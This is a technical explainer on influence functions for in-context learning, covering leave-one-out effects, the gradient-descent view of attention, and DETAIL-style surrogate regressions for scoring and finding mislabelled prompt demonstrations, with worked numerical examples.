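# Influence functions for in-context learning: which examples in a prompt drive a language model's answer, and whether the scores carry over to closed models

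## Few-shot prompts and the question of which examples matter

In-context learning is a language model's picking up of a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (the numerical weights that training fixed). Someone who wants film reviews sorted by sentiment can write down a few sorted reviews, add a new one, and let the model continue the text:

```
the jokes land and the cast is a delight -> positive
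two hours I will never get back -> negative
a warm and funny family film -> positive
dull from the first scene to the last -> positive
a clever script and a perfect ending ->
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, an input with its label. The last line is the query, the input the model must answer. The label on the fourth line is wrong, which may or may not worsen the model's answer.

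*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made such "few-shot" prompts a standard way to use a language model. Its model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and the researchers usually gave it as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the full set. These figures measure the combined effect of the demonstrations, so they don't show which ones raised the accuracy.

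Language models learn to classify sentiment during training, so a correct answer may depend little on the demonstrations in the prompt. Researchers therefore often replace the natural labels with arbitrary ones. In one prompt from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), sentences about food are labeled "foo" and praise for films is labeled "bar", a rule the model can learn only from the demonstrations. *DETAIL* (2024), the paper by Zijian Zhou and colleagues that adapted influence functions to prompts, uses the letters A to E for the same purpose.

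### Why score single demonstrations

An attribution score measures how much one demonstration helped or harmed the answer to a query. If a model labels the query about the clever script "negative", the scores should identify the demonstrations that led to that answer.

Influence scores should also help to find wrong labels, which are easy to spot in a prompt of four examples but harder to find in a long one. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) studies tabular foundation models, which read labelled rows of a table as demonstrations and predict the label of a new row. Its contexts contain up to 4,096 rows. People assemble such contexts from whatever labelled data they have, and may not notice when rows are mislabelled or redundant.

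Another reason to score demonstrations is to save money and time. Providers charge by the token (a word fragment that the model reads), and inference time grows quadratically with prompt length, as *DETAIL* points out. With good scores, a user could remove the lowest-scored demonstrations without losing accuracy.

The scientific reason is that we can't assume we know what a model gets from its examples. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) summarizes a 2022 result by Min and colleagues that models draw mostly on the format of the demonstrations and the set of possible labels, and less on which input goes with which label. To the extent that this holds, the wrong label in the film prompt has little effect on the answer, and a demonstration may matter just because it is the only one to show the word "negative".

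More recent work gives some support to the idea that credit can be divided among demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that carry the task. Adding such a vector to the activations on a prompt without demonstrations can let the model perform the task. They isolated the vector that each demonstration produces and found that a weighted sum of these comes close to the vector of the whole prompt, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. On ordinary prompts, later demonstrations tend to get more of the model's attention. When some demonstrations fit two different tasks, attention shifts to those that fit only one, and it shifts further when information can flow between the demonstrations. So a demonstration's share depends partly on the other demonstrations in the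 prompt. The main results come from one small model, gemma-2-2b, on tasks as simple as naming a country's capital, so they may not carry over to film reviews.

### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest meaning of "this example mattered" is that the answer gets worse without it. To measure this, delete the demonstration, run the model again, and compare the loss on the query. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a lower loss is better. The leave-one-out effect of demonstration $i$ is

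$$\Delta_i = L(\text{query} \mid \text{prompt without } i) - L(\text{query} \mid \text{full prompt}).$$

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 with the full prompt, which is a loss of 0.22. Deleting the first line lowers the probability to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.51, so the line helped, with an effect of +0.29. If deleting the mislabelled fourth line instead raises the probability to 0.90, that line's effect is −0.12, meaning it made the prediction worse.

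The definition requires knowing the correct label of the query. In practice, that means measuring effects on labelled queries and hoping that they carry over to new ones. A variant needs no correct label because it measures the effect on the model's own answer, right or wrong. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses this variant for training examples. A positive score there means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

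Deleting one demonstration at a time can miss the influence of duplicates. Suppose a prompt contains the line about the warm family film twice, and no other line helps with the query. With both copies, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. Deleting either copy leaves the probability at 0.90 because the other copy remains, so each has an effect of zero. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.50, which raises the loss by 0.59. A real model would react a little to the repetition and the shift in position, so the single effects would be near zero rather than exactly zero. Removing every line with a score of zero at once would delete both copies and probably lose the correct answer. One remedy is to score the prompt again after every deletion. Another is to average a demonstration's contribution over many different subsets of the prompt, as Shapley values do, but this takes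 much more computation.

Even the simple version requires $n$ extra runs of the model for a prompt with $n$ demonstrations. Twenty runs may be tolerable, but 4,096 runs over a context of 4,095 rows each are hard to justify for routine use. This motivates the search for a formula that estimates all the effects at once.

### The classical influence function

Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would change if it had never seen a given training point. Statisticians developed them for ordinary training in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Retraining without each point in turn takes far too much computation, so Koh and Liang calculated the effect of giving one point slightly more weight and extrapolated to estimate the effect of removing it.

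Training on points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. At the minimum the gradient of the average loss, its slope in every parameter, is zero. Now give $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The old minimum is no longer quite the minimum, and a first-order expansion shows that the parameters shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the change in the test loss. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so their score is negative for a helpful point. *DETAIL* drops it. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss at $z_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the gradient at the test point, both taken at $\hat\theta$. The influence of $z_i$ on the test loss is then

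$$\mathcal{I} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, g_i.$$

With this sign convention, a positive value means that $z_i$ is helpful, because giving it more weight lowers the test loss. Deleting $z_i$ removes a weight of $1/n$, so the formula predicts that deletion raises the test loss by about $\mathcal{I}/n$. The sign therefore means the same thing as the sign of the leave-one-out effect.

The rightmost term, the gradient at the training point, measures how hard that point pulls on the parameters and in which direction. Points that the model fits badly pull hardest, which is why outliers and wrong labels tend to get large scores. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points, since a pull moves the parameters less in directions that more of those points constrain. A duplicate adds resistance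 in exactly the direction of its twin's pull, so the formula underrates duplicated points much as deletion does. The gradient at the test point then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

For example, a model with one parameter might fit a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2 and 6, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient at a point $y$ is $3 - y$ and the Hessian is 1, so for a test value of 5 the influence of $y$ is $(3-5)(3-y)$.

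| Training value | Influence | Predicted change in test loss on deletion | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 | +6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |

The formula gets the signs and the ranking right but predicts less than half of the largest effect. It assumes a tiny change to the data, and removing one of three points is a big change. This is a concern for anyone applying the formula to a prompt with a handful of demonstrations.

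In Koh and Liang's tests, the changes the estimate predicted closely matched the changes after retraining for a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, and parameters exactly at that minimum. A small neural network whose training had not converged broke these assumptions, but its predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential points.

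They also demonstrated two uses for the scores. In one experiment they removed most of the children from a data set of some 20,000 hospital patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. The resulting model made errors on many children in the test set. For one such error, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list, while the cause was not clear from the model's learned weights. In another experiment they flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam data set and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking the emails in that order repaired the data faster than checking at random or by highest training loss. Both tasks, tracing an error to the examples behind it and finding mislabeled examples, also arise with prompts.

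### Why the formula does not carry over to a prompt

Every factor in the formula involves $\hat\theta$, the parameters learned from the training points. Adding or removing demonstrations in a prompt doesn't change these parameters, so the parameter shift used to derive the formula is zero. Zhou (2024), in the conference slides for *DETAIL*, asks whether one can use the formula for in-context learning (ICL) and answers, "Not directly. There is no 'gradient' for ICL."

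Putting the gradient of a language model's loss on a film review, taken with respect to the model's parameters, into the influence-function formula would estimate the effect of adding the review to the model's *training* data, not its effect in the prompt. To estimate the effect in the prompt, the formula needs a different set of parameters, one that the demonstrations do determine. *DETAIL* gets them from a small regression on the model's internal activations, as do Benihaddadene and colleagues, so the scores can only be as good as how closely the regression matches the model.

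*DETAIL* lists three further difficulties. First, people use few-shot prompts in real time, and most attribution methods are too slow for that because they need either gradients through the whole model or many repeated queries to it. Second, reordering the same demonstrations can markedly change accuracy, but the classical formula treats the training points as an unordered set. Third, the formula treats each training point as one object with one gradient, while a demonstration in a prompt is a run of many tokens. Older methods for explaining language models score each token separately, and adding up the scores of "a", "warm", "and", "funny" may not give the contribution of the labelled review as a whole.

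### White-box and black-box models

A regression on internal activations requires access to those activations. Researchers have it for white-box models, such as those whose weights anyone can download and run. *DETAIL* mostly uses Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b, open models from 2023 that newer ones have since superseded. A black-box model accepts prompts and returns answers, and its owner keeps the rest private. (The "black-box" in the title of Koh and Liang has another sense: a model too complicated to understand, whose gradients are nonetheless available.)

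Leave-one-out effects can still be measured on a black-box model, with the usual one run per deletion, as long as the owner reveals the probability of each label. If the model returns only its answer, a deletion that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.60 may not change that answer, and one has to count changed answers over many queries. Influence scores based on internal activations cannot be computed on a black-box model at all. *DETAIL* names this as a limitation of its method and proposes computing the scores on an open model (the source), then using them to prune or reorder the prompt for a closed one (the target), in its case GPT-3.5.

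The paper argues that scores should carry over to closed models because in-context learning doesn't update any model's parameters, so a good score isn't tied to one particular model. This argument is weak. The part of a score that reflects a wrong label should carry over, since the label is wrong regardless of the model. But a score also reflects how the source model weighs position and neighbouring examples, and a closed model with different training may weigh them differently. Only tests on the closed model can show how much of a score carries over.

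## The assumption that a language model fits a regression to its examples

Theoretical work since 2022 suggests that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, may behave as if it fitted a small regression to the demonstrations during its forward pass (a single run over the prompt). The regression's weights would exist only in the activations for that prompt, and they would depend on the demonstrations as ordinary weights depend on training data. They could therefore serve as the parameters that an influence function for prompts needs. *DETAIL* builds on this view and calls the supposed process an "internal optimizer".

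### From a gradient step to an attention layer

The simplest case goes back to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose each demonstration is a vector $x_i$ with a numerical label $y_i$, and the regression predicts labels as $w \cdot x$. Least squares looks for the $w$ that minimises

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

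The gradient of this loss is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. At $w = 0$ it equals $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Each demonstration contributes its label, weighted by the inner product of its input with the query, which measures how similar the two are.

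An attention layer computes something very close to this. It computes two vectors from every token, a key and a value. To update the last token in the prompt, the layer computes a third vector $q$ from that token and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches $q$. Standard attention passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and add up to 1. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so its output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$. If the key is $x_i$, the value is $y_i$ and $q$ is $x_q$, this sum, scaled by $\eta/N$, is the prediction after one gradient step.

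We can represent each of the four film reviews from the opening example with two numbers, one for praise and one for complaint, and its label with +1 for "positive" or −1 for "negative". The new query, "clever in places but slow, dull and far too long", has praise 1 and complaint 3, and its correct label is "negative".

| Review | Praise, complaint | Label | Similarity to query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
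| the jokes land and the cast is a delight | 2, 0 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| two hours I will never get back | 0, 2 | −1 | 6 | −6 |
| a warm and funny family film | 2, 0 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| dull from the first scene to the last (wrong label) | 0, 1 | +1 | 3 | +3 |

The contributions add up to +1, so the prediction is "positive", which is wrong. Correcting the fourth label would change the sum to −5, and deleting the line would change it to −2, so either would fix the answer.

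An influence function is unnecessary in this case because the last column is already an attribution. Attribution is harder when the regression takes more than one step, because each further step corrects the errors left by the current fit, which makes a demonstration's weight depend on all the others. For example, the first and third reviews have the same two numbers, so a full fit would treat one of them as largely redundant.

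### What happens when transformers are trained on regression

To test whether training would find suitable weights, and not just whether they exist, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on newly generated random regression problems, each with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. The layer and the gradient step also did equally badly on inputs larger than any in training, which is decent evidence that both follow the same rule.

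Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. With ordinary softmax attention, the models matched the construction less closely, though the researchers still considered the agreement good. The derivation puts an input and its label in one token, whereas a normal prompt has them in separate tokens. A two-layer model trained on separate tokens apparently learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer and to take the gradient step in the second. It did this only with softmax in the first layer.

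Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved part of this in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They analysed one linear attention layer trained on random linear regression problems by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. From a suitable starting point, training reaches a global minimum of the loss. When the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the resulting weights are close to those constructed by von Oswald and colleagues. Given a long enough prompt, the trained layer predicts about as well as the best linear predictor.

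*DETAIL* cites this work as proof that the parameters of the internal optimizer can converge during the forward pass, but the convergence theorem is about the network's own weights during training. The difference matters because the classical influence formula assumes parameters at the minimum of the loss, and one gradient step from zero usually stops well short of it. A deep model may get closer. *DETAIL* solves its regression exactly, as though the model had finished the fit, so its computation doesn't depend on how close the model gets.

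### The kernel version

A linear rule on raw inputs can't explain much of what language models do. Transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons, small networks that transform each token separately. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a perceptron $m$ followed by a linear attention layer can carry out gradient descent on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2,$$

so the regression is linear in the transformed inputs $m(x_i)$ while it can be highly nonlinear in the $x_i$ themselves. In the prediction, the inner product $x_i \cdot x_q$ becomes the kernel $k(x_i, x_q) = m(x_i) \cdot m(x_q)$, which measures similarity after the transformation. On a test with sine waves, a trained transformer of this kind behaved much like a perceptron whose output layer takes one gradient step on the demonstrations.

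*DETAIL* relies on this result. It uses a language model's hidden state, the activations at one layer, as $m(x)$ and fits a regression from these representations to the labels. The theory motivates that choice but doesn't really cover it, because $m$ in the proof transforms one token on its own, while a hidden state from the middle of Vicuna-7b has passed through many attention layers and carries information about everything earlier in the prompt. *DETAIL* also adds a ridge penalty on large weights because a representation has thousands of dimensions and a prompt has perhaps 20 demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues say their hypothesis still has to account for penalties of that kind and for noisy data.

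### Do pretrained language models work this way?

Most of the theory describes simplified models that are not used in practice. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reviews this work and lists the usual simplifications: linear attention, a single layer or a single attention head, and data from random linear regressions. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged these limits and expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

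*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) challenges the regression assumption most directly. It separates two hypotheses that had been conflated. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights exist that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights. The evidence supports the first, and it comes from models trained only on sequences of inputs and labels from one family of tasks. A language model is instead trained to predict the next word of natural text, and its ability to learn from demonstrations emerges during that training.

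Some of their objections concern the hand-built weights. These weights include the factor $\eta/N$, which depends on the number of demonstrations, and it isn't clear how a network with fixed weights would get it right for prompts of different lengths. At the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce $k$ and $q$ would have to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. LLaMA therefore doesn't contain this particular construction, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and much denser matrices can have the same product.

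A stronger argument against the assumption is that the order of the examples affects a language model's output. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result whatever the order. Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations from the news data set AG News into ten different orders and recorded how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. They varied considerably more than after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with optimizers that are somewhat sensitive to order. Since a language model reads from left to right, a plain regression on an unordered set of demonstrations can't fully describe what it does.

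They also compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four classification tasks. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations and tested it with none in the prompt. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped much less between the two procedures than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations reached an accuracy of only 0.42 on AG News and 0.49 on the sentiment data set SST-2. It needed 512 examples to reach 0.69 and 0.75, which is comparable to in-context learning with a handful.

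It is debatable how much this counts against the regression theory. Fine-tuning all of a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 passes over eight examples overfits badly, as Shen and colleagues say. Von Oswald and colleagues posit a small regression somewhere inside the model, and never claimed that a prompt has the same effect as such fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this smaller regression by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, and the gap remained. But they couldn't search every place such a regression could be, and they conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis. Theorists have kept working on it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes in its subtitle that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent".

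### Random labels

Changing the labels also tests whether a model learns its task purely by regression on the demonstrations. If it does, labels unrelated to the inputs should reduce its accuracy to chance, because their contributions in the one-step formula cancel out on average. If every label in a two-class task is wrong, every contribution changes sign, so the model's answer should change sign too.

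Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that language models mostly don't fit a regression to their examples. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. They used each model in two ways and counted each use as a separate model, for a total of 12. In "direct" use, the model computes the probability of a label given the input, and in "channel" use, it computes the probability of the input given a label. With 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points on nearly all of the 12 models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

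Labels that were *always* wrong also did surprisingly little harm on some tasks. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, although its performance on classification dropped by nearly 10%. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on in-context learning, lost the least from random labels, at most 0.9 points. This fits poorly with the theory, since MetaICL's training resembles the theorists' set-up more than ordinary pretraining does. MetaICL probably lost so little because its training tasks had natural labels, so it could often infer the task without using the pairing of inputs and labels.

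Other changes to the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Replacing the labels with random English words, paired with the inputs at random, lowered the direct models' performance by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the correct set. So the models do learn from demonstrations, but largely what the inputs look like and which answers are possible.

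The main result is a little weaker than it looks because several of the direct models were hardly better than guessing on many classification tasks even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. A small average loss also doesn't rule out large effects on individual queries. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models learned sentiment or paraphrase detection from the 16 examples in the prompt.

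### What larger models learn from examples

The results differ on tasks whose answers can't come from training. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 pairs of numbers from a randomly drawn function and asked for the value at a new point. They compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian-process regression, which is close to the best possible method here because it is set up for the kind of function being drawn. The models' errors generally approached that standard as the number of pairs grew, and stayed well below those of a rule that copies the value of the nearest known point.

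This is relevant to attribution because the prediction of a Gaussian process is mathematically equivalent to kernel regression with a ridge penalty, so on such tasks large models perform about as well as the kind of regression that *DETAIL* assumes. But two methods can have similar errors and still weigh individual demonstrations differently. The result also comes from lists of numbers and may not hold for text such as film reviews.

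In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether models that predict labels well have also worked out the rule behind them. They invented 48 rules over seven or eight attributes, at most four of which mattered, and showed four open models from 2024 and early 2025 either 100 or 200 labelled examples. The models labelled new cases with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. When the researchers asked for the rule and applied it to the same cases, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.63, and the models typically listed nearly every attribute as relevant. A regression that gives every attribute some weight would produce this pattern, but so would a model that uses the correct rule internally and can't state it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

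As an alternative to regression, Tong and colleagues propose that demonstrations help the model identify a task it knows from training. In their example, the demonstrations pair Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the query is the USA. The task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. If the demonstrations instead pair Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only the largest city fits. On this account, one demonstration can change the answer by ruling out a task, and further demonstrations that rule out the same task add little. A smooth regression may approximate such an abrupt change poorly.

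### Attribution needs less than the theory claims

Attribution requires only that a regression fitted to the model's representations predicts how the model reacts when researchers change the demonstrations. This claim about behaviour is weaker than the claim that the model itself runs a regression, which is about mechanism. If the fitted regression correctly predicts which deletions will make the model's answers worse, its scores are useful even if nothing inside the model resembles gradient descent.

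Once the claim is about behaviour, it no longer matters whether LLaMA's matrices are sparse or whether fine-tuning gives the same outputs as prompting. The objection about order also weakens. The surrogate regression ignores order, but reordering the prompt changes the representations that go into it, so the scores can change too.

Random labels remain a problem, because if a model takes its answer from what it learned in training, flipping a label changes the regression's prediction but not the model's answer. *DETAIL* also has a source of error unrelated to the regression theory. It computes the representations of all demonstrations in one pass over the full prompt, and its formula holds them fixed while estimating the effect of removing one. Actually deleting a demonstration also changes the representations of everything later in the prompt, including the query. The formula omits this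 indirect effect, and its size can only be measured by comparing the estimates with real deletions.

### Why *DETAIL* uses meaningless labels

*DETAIL* uses the letters A to E as labels, which keeps knowledge from training out of the answers. In Subj, one of its data sets, each sentence either gives an opinion about a film or describes a plot. The sample prompt labels opinions B and plot descriptions A. Unlike the random English words that Min and colleagues used, the letter for each class stays the same, except where the experimenters corrupt labels on purpose.

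The letters force the model to use the labels, but a model that can already tell opinions from plot descriptions only has to learn which letter stands for which class. There are two possible assignments, so one correct demonstration is enough. The four classes of AG News allow 24 assignments, and three correct demonstrations from different classes are enough to identify the right one. The surrogate regression probably benefits too. If the model's representations already separate the classes, 20 demonstrations are more than enough to match letters to them, whereas learning to recognise an opinion from 20 examples would be much harder.

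The design does not show how well the scores work on prompts with natural labels, the kind people usually write. When the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model may ignore a wrong label. The regression could still detect the error, because the label disagrees with those of similar demonstrations, but it would overstate the harm to the answer. It is hard to say how often this happens in current models, since the models that Min and colleagues tested date from 2022 or earlier.

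## Computing an influence score from hidden states

*DETAIL* runs the model once over the prompt and does the rest with linear algebra:

1. Run the model on the prompt and keep its hidden states.
2. For each demonstration, and for the query, take the vector at the last token before the label, in a middle layer. This vector is the representation.
3. Optionally, multiply every representation by a random matrix that shortens it to about 1,000 numbers.
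4. Fit a ridge regression from the demonstrations' representations to their labels.
5. Score each demonstration by combining the gradient of its loss in this regression, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the query's loss.

The method needs little computation because it uses the gradients and Hessian of the small regression rather than those of the language model. For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training points, Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes around $np^2 + p^3$ operations. With 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A surrogate regression on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b has 4,096 weights per class, so its Hessian has about 17 million entries, and a computer can invert it in seconds.

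### One vector per demonstration

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, but the regression needs a single vector per demonstration. In the prompts that *DETAIL* uses, each demonstration contains the word "Input", a sentence, the word "Output" with a colon, and a letter as the label. *DETAIL* takes the vector at the colon after "Output". Because the model processes text from left to right, this vector can depend on the whole sentence but not on the label that follows. Earlier research suggested that information flows from the input words towards the label, and that most of it arrives by the middle layers.

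Taking the vector before the label keeps the label out of the representation. Otherwise the regression might recover each label from the vector, and would then fit a wrong label as easily as a right one. The scores still separated helpful from harmful demonstrations when the researchers took the vector at the label instead. The researchers also compared layers in Vicuna-7b and got consistently good results from the later ones.

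The vector at the colon can still reflect the labels of earlier demonstrations. The tabular models that Benihaddadene and colleagues study have only one vector per row, computed from the whole context, including the labels, so it isn't possible to take a vector from before the label.

### The surrogate regression and its penalty

Write $m_i$ for the representation of demonstration $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. The label is "one-hot", meaning that it is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so with four classes the letter B becomes $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The regression has a matrix of weights $\beta$, with one column per class, and minimises

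$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \beta^{\top} m_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the representations and $Y$ the matrix whose rows are the labels. The solution is

$$\beta = H^{-1} M^{\top} Y, \qquad H = M^{\top} M + \lambda I .$$

Apart from a constant factor, $H$ is also the Hessian that the influence function needs.

The penalty $\lambda$ is essential. A prompt with 20 demonstrations gives 20 equations for 4,096 unknown weights per class, so $M^{\top}M$ has no inverse and infinitely many choices of weights fit the labels perfectly. A perfect fit would also give every demonstration zero influence, because the gradient of a demonstration's squared error is proportional to its residual, the prediction minus the label. A small penalty leaves small, unequal residuals, so the scores can distinguish between demonstrations.

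*DETAIL* gives no general rule for choosing the penalty and uses three values. The penalty is 1.0 for query influence in language models. The researchers chose 0.01 for a small transformer they trained on images of handwritten digits, reasoning that a model with fewer dimensions needs less regularization. For finding wrong labels in language models, they used $10^{-9}$, just enough to make the matrix invertible, because a larger penalty would obscure the information in the Hessian's small eigenvalues. The scores for finding wrong labels and for pruning therefore come from different regressions, even on the same prompt. Benihaddadene and colleagues use a penalty of 10 for every data set and both of their models.

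### Query influence and self-influence

With $r_i = \beta^{\top} m_i - y_i$ for the residual of demonstration $i$, and $m_q$ and $r_q$ for the representation and residual of the query, the score in *DETAIL* is, for a single output column and without constant factors,

$$\mathcal{I}_i = (m_q r_q + \lambda \beta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, (m_i r_i + \lambda \beta).$$

With several classes, one computes this for each column and sums the results. The three factors and the sign convention are the same as in the classical influence function, so a positive score means that a demonstration is helpful.

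This score, called query influence, requires the query's correct label, as the leave-one-out effect does. To prune a prompt for new queries, one therefore adds up the scores over a set of labelled queries. The model processes the prompt from left to right, so the representations of the demonstrations don't depend on the query that follows, and the same fitted regression works for every query.

Self-influence uses the same demonstration as both the training example and the query. A high value means that the demonstration has a large effect on its own loss, which happens when the other demonstrations don't support its label. *DETAIL* reuses the vector that the model has already computed for each demonstration, so one run gives the self-influence of every demonstration. Appending a copy of the demonstration to the prompt as a query would take one run per demonstration. The model would also give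 the copy a different vector from the original, because its position and preceding text differ, so the two factors in the score would no longer describe the same point.

### Similarity times agreement

Benihaddadene and colleagues fit the same regression but leave $\lambda\beta$ out of both gradients. What remains of each gradient is the representation times the residual, and the score splits into two factors:

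$$s_i = (m_q^{\top} H^{-1} m_i)\,(r_q^{\top} r_i).$$

The first factor measures how similar the demonstration is to the query, and the second measures how much their residuals agree. Suppose the surrogate predicts $(0.6, 0.4)$ for a query with label $(1, 0)$, so the query's residual is $(-0.4, 0.4)$. A demonstration with the same prediction and label has the same residual, so the agreement is 0.32. If its label is the opposite, its residual is $(0.6, -0.6)$ and the agreement is −0.48. Giving a demonstration more weight moves the surrogate's prediction towards that demonstration's label, so a similar demonstration helps when the query's prediction should move in the same direction.

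This resembles the prediction after one gradient step, in which each demonstration contributes its label times the inner product of its input with the query. Here the residual replaces the label, so a demonstration that the regression already fits well has little influence. The inverse Hessian also shrinks the inner product in directions that many demonstrations share.

Including the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set would therefore count as helpful for recognising another 7. When Koh and Liang included it, many 7s turned out to be harmful, because those images looked so different from the test image that they made the model less certain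 it was a 7.

For self-influence, the two representations are the same and so are the two residuals:

$$T_i = h_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2, \qquad h_i = m_i^{\top} H^{-1} m_i .$$

Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the regression's prediction for a demonstration depends on that demonstration's own label. A demonstration has high leverage when few others are similar to it. Self-influence is therefore highest for demonstrations that the regression fits badly but that still noticeably affect the fit.

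### A worked example

The following example is not from either paper, and its numbers come from applying their published formulas by hand. Suppose the first three demonstrations are favourable reviews of comedies, each with representation $(1, 0)$, and the fourth is a favourable review of a documentary, with representation $(0, 1)$. The label is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the third review is wrongly labelled −1. The query is another favourable review of a comedy, with representation $(1, 0)$ and label +1. The penalty is 1.

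Three demonstrations point in the first direction and one in the second, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 + 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 + 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The labels add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ in the first direction and to 1 in the second. Dividing these sums by the entries of $H$ gives the weights $\beta = (0.25,\ 0.5)$. The regression then predicts 0.25 for every comedy, including the query, whose residual is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$.

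| Demonstration | Label | Residual | Similarity to query | Query influence $s_i$ | Self-influence $T_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, comedy | +1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 2, comedy | +1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 3, comedy (wrong label) | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.234 | 0.391 |
| 4, documentary | +1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Only the mislabelled review has a harmful query influence, and its self-influence is by far the highest. The documentary has no effect on the query because their representations do not overlap.

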